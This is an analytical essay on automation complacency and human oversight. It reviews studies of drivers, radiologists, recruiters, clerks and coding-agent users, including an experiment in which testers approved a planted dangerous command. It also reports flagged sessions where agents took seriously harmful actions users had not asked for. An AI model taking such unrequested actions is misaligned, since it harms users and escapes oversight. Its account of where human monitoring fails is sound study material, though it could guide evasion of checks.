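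Shao and colleagues interpret that last change as people scrutinising high-stakes output most closely before relying on it, but they also warn that oversight may be weakening where it matters most. The figures are consistent with both readings. When the clerk asks why an invoice has a certain tax code, she may be testing the answer, or she may accept whatever explanation she gets.

The language model's labels deserve some caution because the researchers checked them against their own on only ten public conversations per category, and revised the model's instructions until the two matched on those same conversations. People may also edit the output after they leave the website. The study did not measure change with experience, and the programme's design would have made that difficult. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that each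 study drew its own random sample from a short window and that none followed individuals over time.

### The same drivers over a month

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten volunteers driving a Volvo fitted with cameras and sensors. The car's adaptive cruise control managed speed and the distance to the car ahead. A second system, Pilot Assist, also steered to keep the car in its lane, but the driver still had to watch the road and be ready to take over.

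The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more often they handled electronic devices or took both hands off the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which worked on the study, reports in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Cruise control alone had no such effect. Drivers who used it were no more disengaged than when driving manually, and sometimes less.

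Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, applied the same approach to 29 drivers in three groups and also counted activities such as eating and grooming. Two groups were more distracted while using Pilot Assist in the second fortnight than in the first. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month. The researchers couldn't say why the third group differed, because it had newer software and training that emphasised the system's benefits, and had been recruited under a different rule, based on highway mileage.

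*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) summarises a study that comes closer to the problem with approval prompts. It followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. The car reminded drivers to pay attention when it sensed no force on the steering wheel, and a slight nudge was enough to stop the reminder. Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders became 26% more frequent per 1,000 miles, but cases where the driver reacted too slowly and the warnings escalated fell by 64%. Around the time of the reminders, drivers were looking away, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more often than before, though someone who saw only a log of their responses could conclude that they had become more alert.

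The studies followed small groups of volunteers driving cars from 2017 and 2020. They measured attention, not corrections, so they support the second premise, that people check less, more directly than the first. But they compared the same people early and late in the month, so some of the drivers did change.

### Which interventions become rarer

| What researchers counted | Whom they compared | Result |
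|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | New and experienced Claude Code users | Rise from about 20% to over 40% |
| Interruptions per turn | New and experienced Claude Code users | Rise from 5% to 9% |
| Interventions per session | Anthropic staff, August and December 2025 | Fall from 5.4 to 3.3 |
| Pushback per turn | A changing group of developers, January to September 2026 | Level at about 46% |
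| Breakdowns that drew a complaint, per message | A changing group of developers, February 2025 to April 2026 | Fall |
| Rejected plans | No comparison over time | 39% |

The clearest decline is in how often users approve actions one at a time. But they refused only 3% of the requests they saw, so when they switch the prompts off, they give up few actual interventions but many chances to intervene. How much that matters depends on whether they would have noticed a bad request.

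The first premise, that people correct agents less as they use them more, is unproven for corrections in general. Interruptions per turn rise with experience, and pushback has held steady even as agents write more of the code. The two measures that fall both come from periods when the agents were improving. Anthropic suggests that people may be moving their corrections from single steps to plans and finished work, but nobody has shown individual users making this change over time.

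Comparing new and experienced users can't show whether people correct AI agents less as they use them more, because the two groups contain different people. For example, say that 800 of 1,000 new users are cautious and approve everything automatically in 10% of their sessions, while the other 200 are relaxed and do so in 60%. The average is 20%. If only 100 of the cautious users and 150 of the relaxed ones reach 750 sessions, the average among those who remain is 40%. This increase is close to the one Anthropic reported, although no one has changed their habits.

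People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual, since they would have needed about five sessions a day between late September and mid-February. They probably use the agent for their main job, while many newcomers are trying it out.

Anthropic could test whether experience changes users' behavior by looking at the first 50 sessions of users who eventually reached 750. If these users already approved everything automatically in 40% of those early sessions, experience did not change their behavior. If they started near 20%, experience probably did change it, though they would also have used newer versions of the agent over that time.

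## What automation complacency is, and when checking less is reasonable

Complacency is checking less than the error rate and the stakes warrant, so we can't identify it from the amount of checking alone. After a month with Pilot Assist, the Volvo drivers took both hands off the wheel more often than at first. To show that they were paying too little attention, we would also need to know how often the car needed them and how bad a crash would have been. If the clerk opens one draft in four, she is complacent when the assistant gets 10% of them wrong, but she may be using her time well when it gets 0.1% wrong.

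### Complacency and its neighbours

Trust is an attitude, whereas complacency is a way of behaving. The clerk may trust the assistant completely and still read every draft because the auditors insist on it. Or she may distrust it and approve 30 drafts unread because the work week is about to end.

Approval fatigue develops only when a person has to answer many requests. By the 180th prompt of the afternoon, a clerk presses approve before she has taken in the supplier's name. Complacency can set in without any prompts, such as when she monitors a payment run that requires no input from her.

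Attention also declines when people watch for rare signals over a long period, even if they are trying hard. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Grier (2003) attributes the missed signals to prolonged, effortful attention, which drains a limited mental capacity. People on such watches report fatigue, restlessness and headaches, which suggests they are still making an effort. If the clerk has read every draft carefully since nine and misses a duplicate invoice at 12:50, her vigilance has declined, but she has not been complacent.

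Automation bias is following a system's advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each a BI-RADS category, which records how suspicious the image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, reports how often the radiologists chose the right category.

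| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to classify even without bad advice, so the table probably doesn't measure the effect of that advice exactly. But the drop of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced readers seems too large to be explained by hard images alone.

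These radiologists had every image in front of them and had to give an answer for each. For the clerk, complacency mainly lowers l, the chance that she looks properly at a wrong draft. Automation bias can also lower d, the chance that she recognises the error once she looks. For example, she opens the courier's bill, sees that the assistant has filled in "office expense", and finds that plausible. If the field had been blank, she would have written "cost of sales".

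### The flight simulation of 1993

Pilots and accident investigators discussed complacency long before anyone measured how it affected performance. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) described their results in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* as the first empirical evidence of it.

Their 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed the same for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

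After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

The single-task result shows that the participants could see the failures. A decline in vigilance also seems an unlikely explanation, since it should affect someone who only watches. Having other work to do, combined with a routine that behaved the same way minute after minute, weakened detection. An assistant with a steady error rate would give the clerk the same kind of routine, and she also has other work, such as phone calls from suppliers and the month-end accounts.

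Findings from cockpits may not apply to an accounts office. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers on people and automation to find out what applies to office work. They observe that this research has mostly studied tasks of perception and physical control, often in emergencies, and they question whether lessons from plane crashes and nuclear accidents carry over. The clerk should have one advantage, because a draft invoice can wait, while a gauge in a simulator needs attention at a particular moment. If the office isn't too busy, she can set aside an hour to check the queue and do nothing else, which would put her closer to the participants who only monitored.

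### An explanation based on attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and proposed a single model in which complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people distribute their attention.

In the model, a person's character and attitudes affect how much she tends to rely on the system, as do the system's reliability and consistency. When other work competes for her attention, this tendency leads her to neglect the raw information she needs to check the system, such as the original invoice. She may not look at it, or she may look without taking it in. Usually the system is right and nothing bad happens, which strengthens the tendency, though noticing a failure weakens it. Her attention can therefore decline gradually without her ever deciding to check less.

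The model covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when the clerk pays a duplicate invoice that the assistant didn't flag. In a commission error, a person acts on the system's bad advice, as when the clerk accepts the wrong tax code.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a newer eye-tracking experiment that supports the link between bias and attention. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the mammogram readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time. So at least part of their apparent deference to the AI was a failure to examine the image.

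Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

Later results support a weaker version of the claim about experts. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were badly misled, but much less often than their juniors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a sharper difference. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. On the falsely marked scans, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63.3% of their readings without the AI and only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%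 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for the very experienced. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts. Experience seems to offer some protection, though the amount varies by task.

The claim about training has held up somewhat better. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled doctors who had been trained to understand such systems. But he rates the evidence of harm from relying on AI as limited, because it comes from single studies or weak designs. Teaching people about automation's faults also differs from letting them experience a failure, which did change behaviour in a 2008 experiment described below.

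### When a check is worth its cost

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected to how researchers were diagnosing complacency, arguing that a missed failure doesn't prove it. Someone monitoring several things can't watch them all constantly, so even an optimal observer can miss a failure. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that the person checked less often than an optimal observer would.

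They also thought the word unfair. In a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*, they write that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when the fault may lie in "poor systems design". The aviation safety site SKYbrary also calls for an optimal standard, but adds that the optimal rate of looking is very hard to define.

It is easier to define for invoices than for cockpits. Let L be the average loss that the company avoids when the clerk catches an error, and k the cost of checking one draft. With an error rate of e, a check finds and fixes an error with probability e·d, so checking a draft pays when:

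e·d·L > k

Suppose an average error costs £400, a check takes four minutes of the clerk's time, worth £2, and she recognises 80% of the errors she looks at. The cost of checking equals the expected saving when the error rate, e, is 2 ÷ (0.8 × 400), or 0.625%. She should check only when the rate is higher than that.

In her first month, when the assistant got 10% of its drafts wrong, each check was worth £32 on average. At an error rate of 1.25%, a check is still worth £4. But if the rate falls to 0.5%, reading all 1,000 drafts costs £2,000 and catches four of the five errors, which saves only £1,600. The company would be £400 better off if she spent that time on other work.

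The calculation slightly overstates the value of checking because it leaves out the correct drafts that she makes wrong. If she wrongly changes 1% of correct drafts and each of these changes costs £20 to fix, the threshold rises to about 0.69%.

On this argument, not checking is rational when a system is good enough, and a sensible overseer would correct it less often over time. A large trial in Sweden's breast screening programme is close to a real example. It randomly assigned women either to standard reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading supported by AI. Sánchez reports that AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those the readers had missed, were no more common with AI support. The radiologists were not complacent in reading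 less, and the researchers could say so with confidence because they had counted the later cancers. Few offices have a comparable record of the errors they let through.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The clerk doesn't know e. She knows only the errors she has found, and she finds fewer when she checks fewer drafts. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of its drafts wrong, more than three times the threshold, and she opens only 100 of the month's 1,000. Those 100 contain about two errors, of which she recognises one or two. If she remembers this as one or two mistakes in a thousand invoices, she will put the error rate at no more than 0.2% and feel entitled to check even less. She also has about a one in five chance of finding no errors. She would have to read about 600 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.625%.

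People draw conclusions from far less than that. Aerossurance describes a near miss in 2015 in which a gang of British track workers walked back along a railway line while trains were still running. They had done this earlier that day without incident, so they assumed it would be fine after lunch. They all later agreed that complacency had been a factor. Users of AI also judge accuracy by signs that have little to do with it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as evidence that an answer was right. A neatly completed invoice draft may reassure the clerk in the same way.

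The threshold also assumes that errors are spread evenly over time, but they often cluster after a change, such as a software update or a new tax rule. Say the assistant gets 0.2% of drafts wrong in eleven months of the year and 5% in the month after an update. The average for the year is 0.6%, just below the threshold, so a clerk who goes by the average never checks. In the bad month, however, reading every draft would cost £2,000 and save £16,000. She can't tell which month is the bad one unless she reads some drafts. The formula omits this benefit of checking, so some checking may be worthwhile even when no single check saves more than it costs.

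L is also an average, and it is misleading when a few errors cost far more than the rest. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost £40 each to sort out, and the hundredth is a payment of about £36,000 to a fraudster. The average is £400, but the clerk could work for a year or more and see only £40 errors. If she took £40 as the typical loss, she would stop checking whenever the error rate fell below 6.25%, which is ten times the true threshold.

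The calculation works better when applied to each type of invoice separately. Suppose the assistant makes five errors a month, so that a fraud gets into the drafts about once every 20 months, and that the fraud is always among the ten invoices a month that arrive with changed bank details. Checking one of those ten is worth about £144 on average, while checking any other draft is worth about 16p. The clerk should then check all ten and can reasonably ignore the other 990. She would be checking only 1% of the drafts without being complacent.

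Finally, the person who does the checking often doesn't bear the loss. The clerk spends her afternoon reading drafts, while a wrong payment costs the company money or leaves a supplier unpaid. If she feels only a twentieth of the average loss, as embarrassment or a difficult meeting, then L is £20 for her and her threshold is 12.5%. She would have had no selfish reason to check even in the first month.

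In a paper summarised by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones (2012) proposes dropping the word "complacency" and asking instead whether the person perceived the risk and how much risk they were willing to tolerate. If the error rate is 10%, a clerk who believes it is 0.2% has misperceived the risk and needs better information. If she knows the rate and approves the drafts anyway, information won't help, because she is tolerating a risk that falls mostly on other people.

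Moray and Inagaki are right that checking less isn't a fault in itself and that a missed error doesn't prove neglect. But under their argument, the clerk is excused only if the true error rate and everybody's losses justify checking as little as she does. A guess at the rate isn't enough. A finding of complacency also doesn't have to imply blame. If the software company changes the model overnight without telling anyone, she may check far too little the next day through no fault of her own.

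### Measuring people against a standard

Experimenters responded to the objection by comparing what people check with what they ought to check. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do about them. The researchers knew what information a person needed to verify each recommendation, and they measured how much of it the participants looked up.

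The participants checked the aid's recommendations too little, and those who followed a wrong one checked especially poorly. Incomplete checking didn't always lead to a mistake, so missed errors are a poor measure of it. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than those who hadn't.

With this method, researchers no longer infer complacency from a missed failure, but that answers only part of the objection. Bahner and colleagues used complete verification as their standard, and an optimal observer might check less. By that standard, the clerk who stops reading drafts when the error rate is 0.5% is complacent, even though she saves the company money by stopping.

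Counting checks can also make people look more careful than they are. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that some people who followed an aid's wrong advice had not looked up all the relevant information. Others had looked it up but dismissed it because it contradicted the aid, or had seen it without registering what it meant. A log showing that the clerk opened the original invoice would not show either of these last two failures.

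Bagheri and Jamieson came closest to the comparison Moray and Inagaki had asked for. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Their model used a penalty for each pattern of looking, and they applied it to data from an earlier experiment. In this task, unlike the clerk's, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

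People with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the model recommended, so by this standard they did perform poorly. But they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency, which should make people worse as they grow used to the system. The participants might still have been learning to handle several difficult tasks at once. The result casts doubt on complacency as the explanation for poor monitoring in that kind of simulation, but it is weaker evidence about someone who has done the same job for six months and has nothing left to learn about it.

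### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The cost of checking can also explain how a more accurate system could lead to worse decisions. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell’Acqua, 2022) begins with a simple model of a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is qualified. She uses a signal from an AI to work out the probability that the candidate is qualified. She can then accept the more likely answer or pay a cost, C, to investigate and find out for certain. A correct decision is worth 1.

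She investigates only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C. Suppose C is 0.2. If the AI's signal puts a candidate's chances at 70%, accepting the candidate carries a 30% risk of error, which is greater than C, so she investigates. At 90%, the risk is only 10%, so she goes along with the AI. Her decisions are perfect if the AI is useless, because she investigates everyone, and also if the AI is perfect, because she can rely on it without investigating anyone. In between, she accepts some errors to save effort, so accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves.

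The recruiter in this model acts rationally, since she gives up accuracy only when it would take more effort than it is worth to her. Her employer, who wants the right candidates but doesn't have to make that effort, may still be worse off. In the model, an investigation always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua notes that if people could still make mistakes after investigating, as real recruiters do, the curve would be J-shaped instead of U-shaped.

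To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each, at their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They evaluated 44 job applications to pick out the people with strong maths ability. The applications were built from an international survey that had tested adults' maths skills, so each one had a right answer. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with perfect predictions, an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told them how accurate their AI was. They evaluated four applications unaided and eight with the AI, learning each time whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32, for which they received no feedback.

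Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application, clicked through more of its contents and followed the AI's recommendation less often than those with the 85% AI. They also scored significantly better on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Collins (2024) calculates plain accuracy from Dell'Acqua's results. The recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-percentage-point difference between the two AIs was not statistically significant. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026), the Harvard Business School AI Institute's account of the experiment, still calls the results "clear and striking" and says that recruiters with the worse AI outperformed the others. It does not mention that this finding depends on the confidence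 scale.

Collins interprets the same numbers differently. The better AI was right 85% of the time by itself, so the recruiters who worked with it made its results about ten points worse. They must have overruled at least 12% of its correct recommendations to end up at 74.4%, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Dell’Acqua's image of people asleep at the wheel doesn't fit this well, because a recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have scored 85%. These recruiters put in less effort but kept intervening, often wrongly. Vu and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment that may help explain why, in which people working with automation much better than themselves felt they were contributing too little and intervened more than they needed to.

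More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the 75% AI, but worse with the 85% AI or the perfect predictions. Dell'Acqua attributes both results to the experienced recruiters' readiness to rely on their own judgement.

Collins also questions what caused the differences. The recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". They may have reacted to these words more than to the AI's accuracy. He expects the difference in decision quality would disappear if someone repeated the experiment, but he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

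Those are the findings that matter for the second premise, that people correct adaptive systems less partly because they check them less. Dell’Acqua assigned the AI at random, so the recruiters with the better AI did less work because of the AI or how he described it, not because they were less diligent to begin with. However, he told them its accuracy at the start, while the clerk must form her own impression over several months. If she reacts as the recruiters did, she will spend less time on each draft as the assistant improves but still change some correct drafts on a hunch.

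## Whether people still catch the errors that matter

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study put in less effort with a better AI, but their accuracy barely changed. Less checking does harm only if people then miss errors they would otherwise have caught. Two experiments with coding agents in 2026 measured how many deliberately planted errors people caught.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment set up for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the wording had changed.

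Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. This is a true catch rate, unlike the 97% approval rate in ordinary use, because the experimenters knew every approval was a mistake.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve things from the start. If testers did become less careful, they may have grown tired, or they may have come to expect harmless prompts after seeing dozens of them. A break would help the clerk if she were tired, but not if she had come to expect every invoice to be fine.

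The testers also had no work of their own to lose. A developer whose project was at risk might read the command more carefully, so the catch rate could be higher in real use. But people who know someone is evaluating them should be more careful than usual, and these testers still missed six commands in seven.

As with the 97% figure, Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The automated check it was promoting blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. But the company doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in this experiment, and a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. The testers caught only six commands that the check let through, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

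Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. People therefore let harmful actions through in their own projects too. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure what proportion of harmful actions people catch. A language model also graded the sessions.

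The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That would make sense if people read a few important requests more carefully than they read a long series of routine ones, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

### Checks that could not have found the fault

The Anthropic experiment recorded only whether people approved the command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also recorded what people did before they accepted faulty work. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the tests that came with the task in two, and passed those tests but broke one of the stated requirements in the other two. The researchers call this last kind of error a silent defect.

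The participants knew the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result.

One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the fault, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got towards running a test like this.

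| How far people got | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways, which brings the total to 28. In five cases they had the evidence on the screen but didn't understand what it meant.

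If any extra check counts as looking, these programmers looked 92% of the time, but they fixed the defect in only 43% of those cases. In the earlier formula, l was high and d was low. The programmers needed to check for the right thing. Telling them to check more often would have achieved little, because most of them were already checking.

The researchers use these results to distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people believe they have been. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

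People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught it. A manager would therefore learn little by asking the clerk whether she is sure, but might learn more by asking whether she checked this batch more closely than the last one.

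Visible activity didn't distinguish good checking from bad either. People who fixed a defect typed and moved the cursor at about the same rate as people who missed one. But those who fixed it spent 62% of the task without typing and took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with about 43% and 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. The pauses are consistent with reading and thinking, although some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code. Someone looking at her phone would also stop typing, so a long pause in the clerk's log would be weak evidence of careful checking by itself.

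A visible failure may make people more alert, but one correct result afterward may be enough to undo the effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

People fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their results from the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second half, but they recognised more of the defects. Skill also seemed to matter, as the six self-described beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

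The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, because the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The conditions also differed from ordinary work in ways that could have raised or lowered the rate. Two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, which should make people suspicious, but one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. Nobody reviewed code written by a person, so the study can't show that working with an agent made anyone a worse reviewer.

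### Call workers who overrode a faulty score

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, coped better with a faulty system. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to score the risk in each case from 1 to 20. When the tool gave its strongest warning, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

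A technical fault then made some records come through as zeros, so the tool displayed some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with what the workers did.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, call workers sent for investigation almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. The social workers who visited the families then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, but only 15% of the others. The call workers therefore seem to have recognised risk that the score did not reflect. Among cases that should have triggered the strongest warning, they sent about the same share for investigation whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

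They were less successful when the score was too high. They still investigated 57% of the cases that wrongly carried the strongest warning, compared with 66% of all cases that carried it. At lower scores, overestimates had little effect on their decisions.

Before the tool arrived, the workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have received its strongest warning. Afterwards they investigated 71%, so they had not simply ignored it. But a worker who relied mainly on the phone call and gave the score some weight could produce much of this pattern without noticing that a particular score was wrong. The workers may therefore have been making good decisions of their own rather than detecting the tool's errors, which matters for the theory of oversight, though perhaps not for the child.

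De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why the workers did so well. The workers heard the call themselves and could open the original records, so they had evidence that didn't depend on the score. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well.

The programmers had to create their own evidence by thinking of a test the agent's code might fail, while the call workers got theirs as part of the job. The stakes were also far higher for the call workers, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause. The clerk falls between the two groups. She has the original invoice, and suppliers phone her when something is wrong. She also coded invoices by hand for years, but her successor may never have done so.

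### The least practised part of the job

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic argument for worrying about that successor, and eventually about the clerk too. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

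Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, often in an unusual way, which takes more skill than running the plant on a normal day. But operators who only watch get no practice, so their manual skills fade and they find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Bainbridge argues that after enough time, an experienced operator may become inexperienced.

The operator of an automated plant loses track of what is happening. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, so she must act on very little information.

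Bainbridge thought the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand. She expected later generations of operators to lack those skills, and she thought classroom teaching would not make up for this, because this kind of knowledge develops through use and feedback.

If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, it is unclear how the person monitoring it can judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

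Suppose the clerk used to work out the tax on purchases from abroad, and the assistant now does it for her. Two years later the law changes, but the assistant keeps applying the old rule and makes 100 errors that month. She reads every draft with full attention, but she is out of practice, and her chance of recognising an error has fallen from 80% to 50%. She misses 50 errors instead of 20. She isn't complacent, and reminding her to pay attention wouldn't restore her knowledge.

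Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before their experiment, and one similarly reported coding skills that were "getting rusty". But neither the argument nor the interview shows how quickly skills fade. A clerk who studies each draft still gets some practice, and Bainbridge accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay experienced.

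### Doctors working without the AI

The most direct evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system was on only some days, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

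Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of these 648 unaided examinations, down from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The difference remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work might explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase in examinations to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more people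 from the waiting list. The patients may therefore have differed too.

Another figure suggests that lost skill isn't the whole explanation. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had done before it was introduced. If the AI helps at all, something other than lost skill probably made detection harder in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because exposure to it makes doctors' unaided examinations worse.

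The study also doesn't show whether the doctors missed the growths that mattered most. They found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before and 0.063 after. These growths were so rare that the true number could have risen or fallen by nearly half without the study detecting it.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and counted those in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

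| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The confidence intervals were narrow enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because they had almost a year and a half more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss, and several of them did few examinations in that phase.

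The two studies also asked different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. In that case, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to help, not because they had forgotten how. The clerk might do the same on a day when the assistant was offline, and recover within a few weeks.

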